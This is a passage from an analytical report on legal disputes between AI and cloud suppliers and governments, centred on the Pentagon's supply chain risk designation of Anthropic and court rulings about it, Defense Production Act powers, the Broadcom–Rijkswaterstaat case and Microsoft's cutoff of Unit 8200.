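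The department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, as Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out, but it chose a rarely used statute instead. That choice made a large difference to companies that did business with Anthropic. The agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. One partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to weapons. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the government's actions meant for them.

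Negotiations continued after Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat in his memo of 2 March. On the morning of 4 March, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two accounts of the same conversations

Michael's memo gives four reasons why the risk had grown: Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law; it asked for an "approval role in the operational decision chain"; it used the negotiations for publicity and became hostile in the press; and its leaders questioned a use of Claude during active military operations.

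Michael used "approval role" to mean the real-time calls for exceptions that, by his account, Anthropic's leaders had asked for on 4 December. Judge Lin described the same proposal as an offer to permit exceptions, and she found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for control over operations beyond the usage policy itself. Without the offer, the department would have faced the same two prohibitions with no way to request exceptions, so Michael's real objection was to the prohibitions. His phrase "operational decision chain" makes the proposal sound much broader than the evidence supports.

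The query about an operation was the exchange with Palantir over the raid that captured Maduro. The memo attributed it to Anthropic's "leadership". In a sworn statement two weeks later, Michael attributed it to one unnamed executive who had commented to a software vendor. The California record doesn't show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task, or thought the raid illegal or wrong. Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic did to stop Claude's use, and Amodei told the department before 27 February that the company had no objection.

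According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's majority relied on government evidence that Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. If this refers to the same exchange, the two courts had quite different accounts of what somebody at Anthropic said, and the majority's was less innocent. The majority only had to decide whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, so it could uphold him without settling which account was right.

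Amodei was also harsher in private than in his public statements. In an internal memo of 27 February, which The Information published on 4 March, he called the safety arrangements in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal "safety theater". He told staff that much of what OpenAI and the department were saying was "just straight up lies", and that the government disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. The government later cited the memo in court as a reason for distrust. But the memo was probably not a reason for the designation, because nothing suggests that officials had seen it when Hegseth signed on 3 March.

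The government's explanation changed during the case. On 17 March, Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In a second sworn statement a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in new versions of the model. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

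### Claude in the Iran war, and Mythos

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after the two directives, and the department used Anthropic's tools in the war despite having just declared the company a threat. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that, according to people familiar with the work, Claude was still supporting operations against Iran in late September, and staff had used Anthropic's tools, including its more powerful Mythos models, throughout the dispute. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, a Polish summary of the same BBC interviews, reports that Claude and other language models inside Maven helped identify possible targets from satellite images and drone footage, and that the technology also helped prepare one-page reports for commanders.

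Other parts of the government wanted more of Anthropic's technology. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, which offered Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, and it put resources into the work at no cost to national security customers. Amodei met senior White House officials ten days later. According to news reports that Judge Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, began deploying Mythos around the same time.

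Lin counted the collaboration over Mythos, along with the Defense Production Act threat and Michael's "very close" email, as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. The wartime use of Claude would be weaker evidence, because a commander who has built a system around one supplier's product cannot safely remove it in the first week of a war, even if he distrusts the supplier. That explains why the department kept the old Claude models, but not why officials were adopting new Anthropic models.

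The department announced on 5 October that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". Trump had met Amodei twice at the White House the previous week.

### "Subvert" and "manipulate"

The first rulings were provisional. On 26 March Lin suspended the two directives and the section 3252 designation. On 8 April the three D.C. Circuit judges who later decided the case refused to suspend the other designation (*Order*, 2026). According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the harm of having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during a war. As a result, MeriTalk reported, defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, and other agencies could keep using it.

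The final rulings split in roughly the same way as the earlier ones. On 27 August Lin struck down the section 3252 designation and the directives. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two to one. Much of the difference between the rulings comes from a few words in the two laws.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | a person |
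| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Must there be a bad motive? | Yes, according to both courts | No, according to the D.C. Circuit's majority |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin read section 3252 as describing covert acts by an enemy, not a company openly insisting on a contract term. Congress passed the law in 2010 out of concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the department's 2012 instructions refer to foreign intelligence services and terrorists. Lin noted that almost any software vendor could try to slip an unwanted function into an update. In her view, Anthropic differed from other vendors because it had asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

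Judge Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, who formed the majority in Washington, accepted that section 3252 requires a bad motive but held that section 4713 does not. Under section 4713, they said, to "manipulate" a system can mean simply to arrange, operate or control it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to decline certain tasks, even if its reasons are good. Associated Press quotes the majority as saying that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

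Judge Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe, she thought section 4713 requires the same malicious intent as section 3252, so the department had used it unlawfully. At the hearing in May, she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*).

The wording gives each reading some support. In the majority's favor, Congress put "maliciously" before only one item on the list, which would have been unnecessary if the whole list already implied malice, and a supplier can extract data without meaning any harm. Against the majority, "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and readers normally take such a general phrase to cover similar acts. The majority's reading is also very broad, since every software company arranges and controls what its product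 does.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, which criticises the ruling, asks whether a cloud company that threatens to suspend a service over unpaid bills would now be a supply chain risk. The majority would presumably answer that the secretary must also act reasonably, but the judges treated reasonableness as a loose test. According to Steptoe, they resolved unclear points in the government's favour because national security was involved.

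### Was it punishment for speech?

The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted, and differences in wording cannot explain that disagreement. A company that claims retaliation must show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

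The government argued that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without being penalised, and that the department acted only after he refused its clause. It also pointed out that the department kept negotiating after he spoke out. Amodei both refused and criticised the clause in his statement of 26 February. The penalties came a day later, so their timing is consistent with either the refusal or the criticism having provoked them.

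Judge Lin relied mainly on other evidence. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk increased when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" through the press. The penalties went far beyond what a failed negotiation required. Government lawyers also wrote that the department feared secret changes to the model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", so accepting the clause would not have removed the risk. That is difficult to reconcile with the ultimatum of 24 February, when Hegseth offered to drop the designation if Anthropic accepted, unless he was prepared to keep a supplier he thought might sabotage the department.

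Lin also distinguished the government's role as a customer from its role as a sovereign. Courts give a public body more freedom to drop a contractor over speech than to punish a citizen for it, because the body has work to get done. Lin held that this extra freedom did not apply, because a dissatisfied customer doesn't forbid third parties to trade with the supplier, and that the government would have lost even if it did apply.

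Anthropic won some of its claims in California, but Lin rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude.

The D.C. Circuit's majority agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the government had harmed it, but found "no causal connection" between the speech and the harm. It concluded that the department removed Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term. The majority also said that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, which is true of her reading of section 3252 but harder to accept on the government's motive. The best reconciliation is that the courts reviewed different measures. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott as well as a designation, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the department's own supply chain, which looks much more like an ordinary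 buying decision. Even so, Hegseth made both designations on the same day and in the same dispute, and it would be strange if one was a reprisal and the other had no connection with speech.

The courts also disagreed over whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first. Lin thought it should have, because the company could have corrected the department's mistaken belief that Anthropic had remote access to deployed models. She also found that the department had skipped the safeguards in section 3252. Hegseth told Congress that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but did not say which ones he had considered. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, provided it instead. He said that a reorganisation had given his office the job.

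The majority in Washington cited the urgency of a war that began within days and found that Anthropic had a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion afterwards. It treated any procedural lapses as harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That prediction may well be correct, but as a general rule the reasoning has the odd effect that an official who has already made up his mind owes a company less of a hearing than one still open to persuasion.

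### After the rulings

Anthropic petitioned on 13 October for a rehearing by the panel or the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor. The government opposed the petition on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

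Full courts rarely grant petitions for rehearing, but this one is more likely to succeed than most. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive, and he expects it to rehear this case. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

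In the meantime, the scope of the surviving designation is uncertain. Contractors may have to find out where they use Claude in work for the department, report it, and stop if told to. But by mid-October the department had not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting database, which Steptoe says it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. The department had also suggested that contractors must keep Anthropic's products off certain systems even for work unrelated to department contracts. Steptoe doubts that FASCSA authorizes this.

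### Who held the stronger hand

Cancelling the July agreement alone would have cost Anthropic at most $100 million a year. Anthropic's executives estimated that the full set of directives and designations would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". Even if that means only $2 billion, it is at least twenty times the yearly value of the agreement. The threatened loss was this large because the government could press other companies to stop buying from Anthropic.

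Anthropic made these estimates itself while asking a court for protection. The government answered that the company's revenue and valuation had risen and that agencies had not yet terminated its federal contracts. Judge Lin gave this little weight, because her injunction had already suspended most of the measures by then. Anthropic's growth under the injunction doesn't show what would have happened without it. The designation that survived is much narrower than the set of measures Anthropic based its estimates on, so the actual loss is probably smaller.

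Anthropic still refused. By the test in the first section, it valued the two limits more than the loss it expected, which was smaller than the threatened loss because a court might step in, as Lin did 27 days after the directives. Anthropic could also count on income from customers with no connection to the military.

The department was vulnerable because replacing Claude took time. It had agreements with three rivals, and OpenAI announced a further deal within hours of the break, but signing a contract with another developer did not put its model into Maven. A former senior defence official told the BBC of concern about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI and other tools. Hegseth had allowed six months, until late August. The department announced that it had finished on 5 October, 220 days after his directive. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, told the BBC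 that the delay showed such systems "are not just plug and play".

For those seven months, during a war, Anthropic supplied something the department could not quickly replace. A supplier able to withdraw it would have had great leverage, but Anthropic could not switch off the deployed models and had promised to help with the transition. The department's dependence therefore delayed Anthropic's removal but did not win the company any concessions on the contract.

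By October, OpenAI's tools had spread through some of the military departments, and Google and xAI also had contracts. The government had shown that it could do most of its military work without Anthropic. It clearly had more power than Anthropic over who supplies the Pentagon, and Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer. But the government could not make the company drop its two limits on Claude, which was what it had originally wanted.

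Other suppliers have to judge their own chances by this outcome. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without warning. OpenAI says it obtained written exclusions for the same uses, so the department may tolerate limits from a company it is not in dispute with. A smaller developer that depended on defence work might not have survived the 27 days before the injunction, and it would have had no equivalent of Mythos to bring the White House back to negotiations.

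## What a provider may refuse and a government may compel

The Pentagon ended its relationship with Anthropic before the company had any reason to test its right to withdraw. A provider has the most legal freedom to refuse a government before it signs a contract, and much less while the contract runs. A government can also use powers that ordinary customers lack, though in the United States the President needs a statute for most of them, and Congress sometimes lets the main statute lapse.

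### Before the contract

American companies generally have no duty to bid for government work. They can decline because they dislike the price, the policy or the customer. A company that wants the work can propose its own commercial terms, such as an AI developer's usage policy, because Congress told agencies in the 1990s to prefer commercial products and to buy them much as other customers do. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which supports Anthropic, argues that government and industry have relied on these commercial practices for decades.

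Insisting on that term has become riskier since September, when the D.C. Circuit let the government treat a supplier's limits on use as a supply chain risk. The ruling allows the government to exclude a supplier but not to force it to sell, which would require the Defense Production Act.

### While the contract runs

Standard cloud terms give providers broad rights to suspend or end service. Amazon's customer agreement, for example, has long let AWS suspend an account on notice if AWS determines that the customer's use creates a security risk, could expose AWS to liability, or breaches the agreement. The customer can dispute that decision only after AWS has made it, and usually still owes fees in the meantime. AWS can also end the agreement without giving a reason, on 30 days' notice. The hypothetical ministry in the first section, which needed 90 days to move and lost $2 million a day without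 its cloud, would be without service for 60 days and lose $120 million.

Large governments seldom accept such terms unchanged. US federal contracts normally contain a disputes clause, which requires the contractor to "proceed diligently" with the work while a dispute is pending. If a provider believed that an agency was breaking its usage policy, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. The provider sends a written claim to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract.
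2. The officer decides the claim. On a large claim this can take months.
3. If the provider disagrees, it can appeal to a board of contract appeals or sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which may take years.
4. The provider keeps supplying the service throughout. If it stops, the government can terminate the contract for default and charge the provider the extra cost of a replacement.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, has long applied the same rule to commercial software. A licensor that thinks the government is in breach must keep performing while it pursues its claim. The government began rewriting its procurement rules in 2025, so clause numbers and wording can differ between older and newer contracts. But the duty to keep working has a firmer basis in the Contract Disputes Act of 1978, which expressly allows agencies to demand it.

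A contractor may stop work if the government's breach is serious enough, but if a judge later decides that the breach was minor, the contractor has defaulted. An AI provider would find it hard to predict how a judge would rule. An agency might use a model properly for thousands of tasks and improperly for one, and the provider would have to guess whether that one use released it from the whole contract.

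Where the disputes clause applies, a provider must keep working until the dispute is resolved. This addresses much of AFPI's worry about a supplier that objects in the middle of an operation. But it is a serious weakness for anyone who wants providers to stop abuses, because the abuse can continue while the case is pending.

The disputes clause does not cover everything the Pentagon buys. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was an "other transaction agreement", a type of contract generally exempt from the ordinary procurement rules, so the two sides had to negotiate their own terms for disputes. Anthropic also supplied Claude through other companies' platforms. The clause binds the company that contracts directly with the government, and that company's suppliers have a similar duty only if their own contracts include one.

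If the department already holds a copy of the model, withdrawing permission to use it may achieve little. When the government infringes a copyright, or authorises a contractor to do so, federal law limits the owner to suing the government for money and rules out an order to stop the use. It is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, but if it does, Anthropic could have received compensation while the military kept running Claude.

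### Renewal and "any lawful use"

A provider regains much of its freedom when the contract ends, which may be later than it expects. Many federal contracts give the government options to extend them on terms already agreed, and the contractor cannot refuse. A common clause lets an agency require up to six more months of services, and another makes a departing contractor help its successor for up to 90 days. A provider that wants to change its usage policy should therefore plan around the latest date to which the government can extend the contract.

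At renewal the government can also ask for different terms. Hegseth's January memorandum gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. Under such a clause, a provider can still object that a use is illegal. But if the contract also has a disputes clause, the provider must keep working until the dispute is resolved, which leaves it almost no way to interrupt a use it objects to.

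GSA tried to extend this approach well beyond the military. On 6 March 2026, a week after the government broke with Anthropic, it released *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), a draft clause for contracts through which agencies buy commercial products. The draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for any lawful purpose. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) also quotes a requirement that a system "must not refuse" to produce outputs because of the provider's "discretionary policies". This would have restricted refusals built into the system as well as promises in the contract. The clause would also have overridden any conflicting commercial terms, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. In its example, a 200-person company selling a document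 tool to the veterans' department would have had to certify that its AI supplier complied, even though it had bought the supplier's model on click-through terms it could not negotiate.

After industry objected, GSA postponed the clause and then published a much narrower version on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new version drops the "any lawful" licence. The government could use a language model only for the purposes and work defined in the contract, and only with its commercially available features. Contractors would not have to disclose model weights, but they would still have to follow "unbiased AI principles", which forbid steering a model's answers towards an ideology. An agency would have to give written notice and a chance to fix a breach before terminating a contract over it.

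The June version is also only a proposal, and GSA took comments on it until 3 August. It would not stop an agency from negotiating an "any lawful use" term for a particular contract or withdraw Hegseth's instruction to the military. But GSA dropped the demand within about three months because suppliers objected together. Anthropic had refused much the same demand alone and lost the Pentagon as a customer.

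### Orders under the Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act, a law dating from the Korean War, lets the President require a company to put the government's orders ahead of everyone else's. Officials routinely use this power through rated orders. An agency marks an order with a priority rating and a delivery date, and the company normally has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject it, depending on the rating. Once the company accepts, it must reschedule other work if necessary and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. Wilfully violating these rules is a crime.

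A rated order for a hosted AI model would put the buyer's requests ahead of other customers'. Suppose a provider can process 100,000 requests an hour, and the military sends 20,000 while other customers send 95,000. The provider would process all of the military's requests and 80,000 of the others, leaving 15,000 to wait. The delayed customers cannot recover damages from a provider that was obeying the order. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that this protection is one of the few parts of the Act without an expiry date.

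A company can reject a rated order on limited grounds. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, discusses two that matter for AI. The buyer may be unwilling to meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or the order may be for something the company doesn't supply. Rozenshtein's summary is that both grounds apply "unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise", so another part of the same administration can remove them.

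The President can go further by requiring a company to accept a contract or by allocating materials and services on whatever conditions he considers necessary. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War, but has rarely used the allocation power since. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The report describes these as conditions on the whole title of the statute. The statute itself applies them only to controlling a material's general distribution in the market, so they may not protect a company that receives a single order.

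Most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved that date to 11 December as part of a stopgap funding law, which Trump signed on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Act was therefore still in force in November, and Trump had used its funding powers for the oil industry on 22 October. Congress has let the Act lapse before, most recently from October to November 2025. According to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, agencies can't issue new rated contracts during a lapse, but they can arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already carry a rating. If the Act lapses after 11 December, a company with such a contract might therefore still receive rated orders.

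A bill before Congress would extend the Act to 2031 and limit the President's use of its priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. The President can declare a national emergency himself, which weakens the limit.

### Removing limits and retraining

Hegseth's threat to use the Act against Anthropic raised the unsettled question of whether the government can use it to compel a company to make a product the company thinks unsafe, or to dictate terms of service. An expert quoted by Courthouse News Service said the government had never used it for either purpose. Joe Biden had applied the Act to AI, but only to make developers report on their training and safety tests.

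Rozenshtein separates two things the government might demand. The first is the same Claude model without the contractual limits. The government would argue that it was ordering an existing product on different terms, and that the President's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary covers this. Anthropic would answer that the limits are part of what it sells, and that it offers nobody Claude without them. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is certain to win, but that the broad wording slightly favours the government.

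The government can also point out that Anthropic could not enforce its two exclusions on a deployed model, so removing them from the contract would not have changed the software. In Anthropic's favour, it had kept those exclusions through every concession it made to the department, which is good evidence that they were "regularly established terms" and not invented to avoid an order.

The government might instead demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove refusals, which looks much more like ordering a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest court, argues that if Congress had wanted companies to make things they don't ordinarily supply, it should have said so clearly. Some agencies have read the Act more broadly, and its definition of services includes developing critical technology. But the Supreme Court has been sceptical of agencies that claim vast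 powers under vague laws, most recently when it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused to order this because the government was asking for authority that Congress had chosen not to give. But the FBI was relying on a general law about court orders, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion. The government would therefore start from a stronger position against Anthropic. The company could argue that its training choices are speech and that the government may not force it to express values it rejects. Courts have not settled whether this argument holds for AI models.

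Compelled retraining would also have a practical weakness. The department said it feared that Anthropic might put unwanted behaviour into a new model, yet an order to retrain would have made Anthropic's engineers do the work against their will. If it had the skill, the department could have avoided this by training its own copy further, but then it would have needed rights over the weights more than it needed Anthropic's labour.

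Anthropic would probably have complied under protest and asked a court to block the order within days. This was never tested because the administration apparently dropped the threat in favour of the supply chain designation, as Lawfare reported. A threat can still work without a court ruling because, as Baker observes, the mere availability of a power may be enough to get a result through consultation. In November 2026 Pentagon leaders reportedly considered using the Defense Production Act as leverage to make Nvidia reinstate its chief executive, though the Act offers no clear way to install a chief executive. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* relays this from The Washington Post, which cited three anonymous sources. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place.

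### Seizure

The government might also try to seize a model or a data centre. The leading case on this is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the troops, so he ordered Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The owners sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled for them six to three.

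Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the President's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that power. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act as it then stood, allowed seizures under certain conditions. The government admitted that it had not met those conditions and called the Act's procedure too slow. Five years earlier, Congress had considered letting the President seize businesses in labour disputes and had decided against it.

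Later courts have relied most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who thought the President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the President acts against its will. An order to put the military's requests first falls in the first category. An order to seize Claude's weights under the Defense Production Act would probably fall in the last, because Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. Forced retraining is hard to place because the dispute is about whether Congress authorised it.

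*Youngstown* limits seizure without authorization from Congress, but Congress still authorizes some seizures. A provision of the Selective Service Act of 1948, the other statute Truman could have used, still lets the President take over a plant whose owner refuses certain defence orders for "articles or materials". The government would have to persuade a judge that model weights are articles or materials. It would also owe compensation for what it took, and putting a price on a copy of a leading AI model would be difficult.

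### Broadcom and Rijkswaterstaat

A Dutch government agency obtained a court order against Broadcom, one of its suppliers, in 2025 without using any emergency law. The agency, Rijkswaterstaat, runs the country's main roads, waterways and flood defences. Its systems relied on VMware, software that lets one physical server do the work of many. After Broadcom bought VMware for $69 billion, it stopped selling permanent licences and moved customers to subscriptions. This raised Rijkswaterstaat's price by 85%, according to GIXtools' *Dutch court forces Broadcom to support VMware migration after 85% price hike*.

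The agency faced the hold-up problem in an ordinary commercial dispute. It owned permanent licences, so it could lawfully run the software indefinitely, but without support it would get no security fixes, and it could not move everything to another product quickly. Broadcom extended its support several times, the last time to 23 July 2025. It refused to help with the migration after that date or to hand over source code so that the agency could maintain the software itself.

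Rijkswaterstaat went to the District Court of The Hague, which ruled in its favour on 27 June, 26 days before support was due to end. The judge found that Broadcom had breached its duty of care to the agency. The judge ordered Broadcom to provide updates, security fixes and technical help for up to two years while Rijkswaterstaat moved away from its software, or pay a penalty of €250,000 a day, up to €25 million, as Techzine's *Court orders VMware to provide support to Dutch ministry* reports. The agency had to pay €1.76 million a year for the support, according to ITdaily's *Court imposes penalty on Broadcom*.

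After 15 days of refusal, the penalties would have exceeded everything Broadcom could earn from the order in two years, and after 100 days they would have reached the maximum of €25 million. A company of Broadcom's size could afford that, and might even have paid it to discourage other customers from suing, but it would have gained little from this one customer.

The order gave Rijkswaterstaat time to leave, which a customer facing a cutoff usually lacks, but not a permanent right to the old arrangement. ITdaily reports that the judge based the duty on how Broadcom and VMware had behaved, so a customer that doesn't run flood defences might be able to use the same argument. But the ruling came from preliminary proceedings, in which a judge decides quickly on limited evidence, and an appeal or a full trial could reach a different result. The case was also easier to decide than a sanctions case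 would be, because no foreign law prohibited Broadcom from supporting the agency.

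## Whether withdrawal by a private supplier changes what a government does

Broadcom wanted more money from Rijkswaterstaat, but other suppliers have left governments because they objected to what those governments were doing. In some of these cases, enough is now known to ask whether the government then changed its behavior. Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit, Google left the American military's Project Maven, drug makers stopped supplying US states that execute prisoners, and a rifle maker boycotted California's police.

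People who call a withdrawal a success can mean quite different things. It may have stopped the conduct, or only made it slower or more expensive. Or it may have ended the supplier's own part and changed nothing else, which is all the complicity argument asks for. A supplier's own records can usually show whether it has stopped supplying. The other effects depend on a comparison:

effect of withdrawal = what the government did − what it would have done with the service still running

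Nobody can observe what a government would have done if its supplier had not withdrawn. The nearest substitutes are what a similar government did when it kept its supplier and the trend from before the withdrawal. Only the case of execution drugs offers much evidence of either kind.

| | What the supplier withdrew | Its objection | Replacement | Time to replace | Conduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
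| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Some cloud storage and AI services | Mass surveillance | Reportedly Amazon's cloud | Days for the files, unknown for the processing | Unknown |
| Google and Project Maven, 2018–19 | Renewal of a contract for image recognition | Military use of its AI | Palantir, Anduril and others | Under a year | Expanded |
| Barrett and California, from 2005 | Rifle sales and repairs | A ban on .50-calibre rifles | Other makers and gunsmiths | Probably short | Ban stayed in force |
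| Drug makers and US states, from 2011 | Anaesthetics | Use in executions | Other drugs, pharmacies and methods | Weeks to 13 years | Continued, with long pauses in some states |

### Unit 8200 moved its recordings first

Unit 8200 collects signals intelligence for the Israeli military. *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reports that the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for giving the unit its own area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The unit then built a system that stored recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls a day. Microsoft says Nadella was not told what kind of data the unit meant to store (The Decoder, *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use*, 2026).

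Unit 8200 had gone to Microsoft because it lacked the infrastructure "to bear the weight of an entire population's phone calls", according to intelligence sources quoted in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025). By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. It is unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200, but the Guardian's sources put the archive of calls at up to 8,000 terabytes, in a passage reprinted by the German research group IMI (2025). A supplier seems to have a great deal of leverage over a customer that can't store its own data.

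The Guardian published its investigation with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call on 6 August. Within days, according to Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled the unit's subscriptions on 25 September, 50 days after the article appeared. Moving so much data sounds slow, but one 100-gigabit connection running without a pause would need only about a week:

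8,000 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 640,000 seconds ≈ 7.4 days

If this account is right, the newspaper article prompted the move, and the data was gone before the cutoff. Microsoft could hardly have acted on 7 August, though, because it had to find evidence without reading the files. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. Giving a customer this fair chance to respond also gives it time to leave.

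An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that Microsoft's cutoff did "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) reports that Unit 8200 lost large-scale data processing, including AI tools, and that Azure had let it work at a scale its own servers could not match. The unit could have kept every recording and still lost its fastest way of searching them. But the official spoke anonymously and had reason to play down the loss. Neither article gives the number of calls the unit could process before and after the cutoff, so outsiders can't tell whether it slowed the surveillance, or by how much.

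It is also unclear where the recordings went. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's questions about the reported plan to use Amazon Web Services. Microsoft's summary, published in June 2026, cites only "public reporting at the time" as its source for the plan. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the surveillance resumed at Amazon, or that it ended.

Microsoft can more plausibly claim to have ended its own part in the surveillance, but it may not have ended it completely. The military had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the surveillance from moving to one of those. Microsoft bars itself from reading customers' content, so it cannot easily check whether this has happened. In June 2026 it was still selling the ministry cloud and AI services, including language translation. The Associated Press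 had reported earlier that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls. Microsoft has not explained how it would know whether the ministry now uses the translation service only for harmless documents.

### What has come out since

Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* (May 2026) reports that after the cutoff, Microsoft's head office went on to investigate other military units' use of Azure, and whether managers in Israel had been open with it about that use. Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left, as did several managers in its governance department, and Microsoft France took over the office for a time. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) presents Haimovich's departure as a career move and praises the team's growth under him. Globes does not name its source for the inquiry, and Microsoft declined to comment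 on the article.

In August 2025 Microsoft promised to publish the review's factual findings. Its June 2026 summary adds very little to what Smith told employees in September 2025 and doesn't mention the departures. It also announces changes to Microsoft's procedures, such as closer checks before it signs national security contracts, more oversight of employees who hold foreign security clearances, and an anonymous channel for reporting misuse. These changes may affect later contracts more than the cutoff affected Unit 8200.

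Moving the recordings may also have made them harder for regulators to examine. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees Microsoft's European headquarters, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*. The group alleges that Microsoft's processing of the data facilitated war crimes and that the company obscured evidence of illegal processing. If the commission upheld these allegations, it could impose penalties on Microsoft beyond the loss of one customer's business.

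### The Nimbus terms

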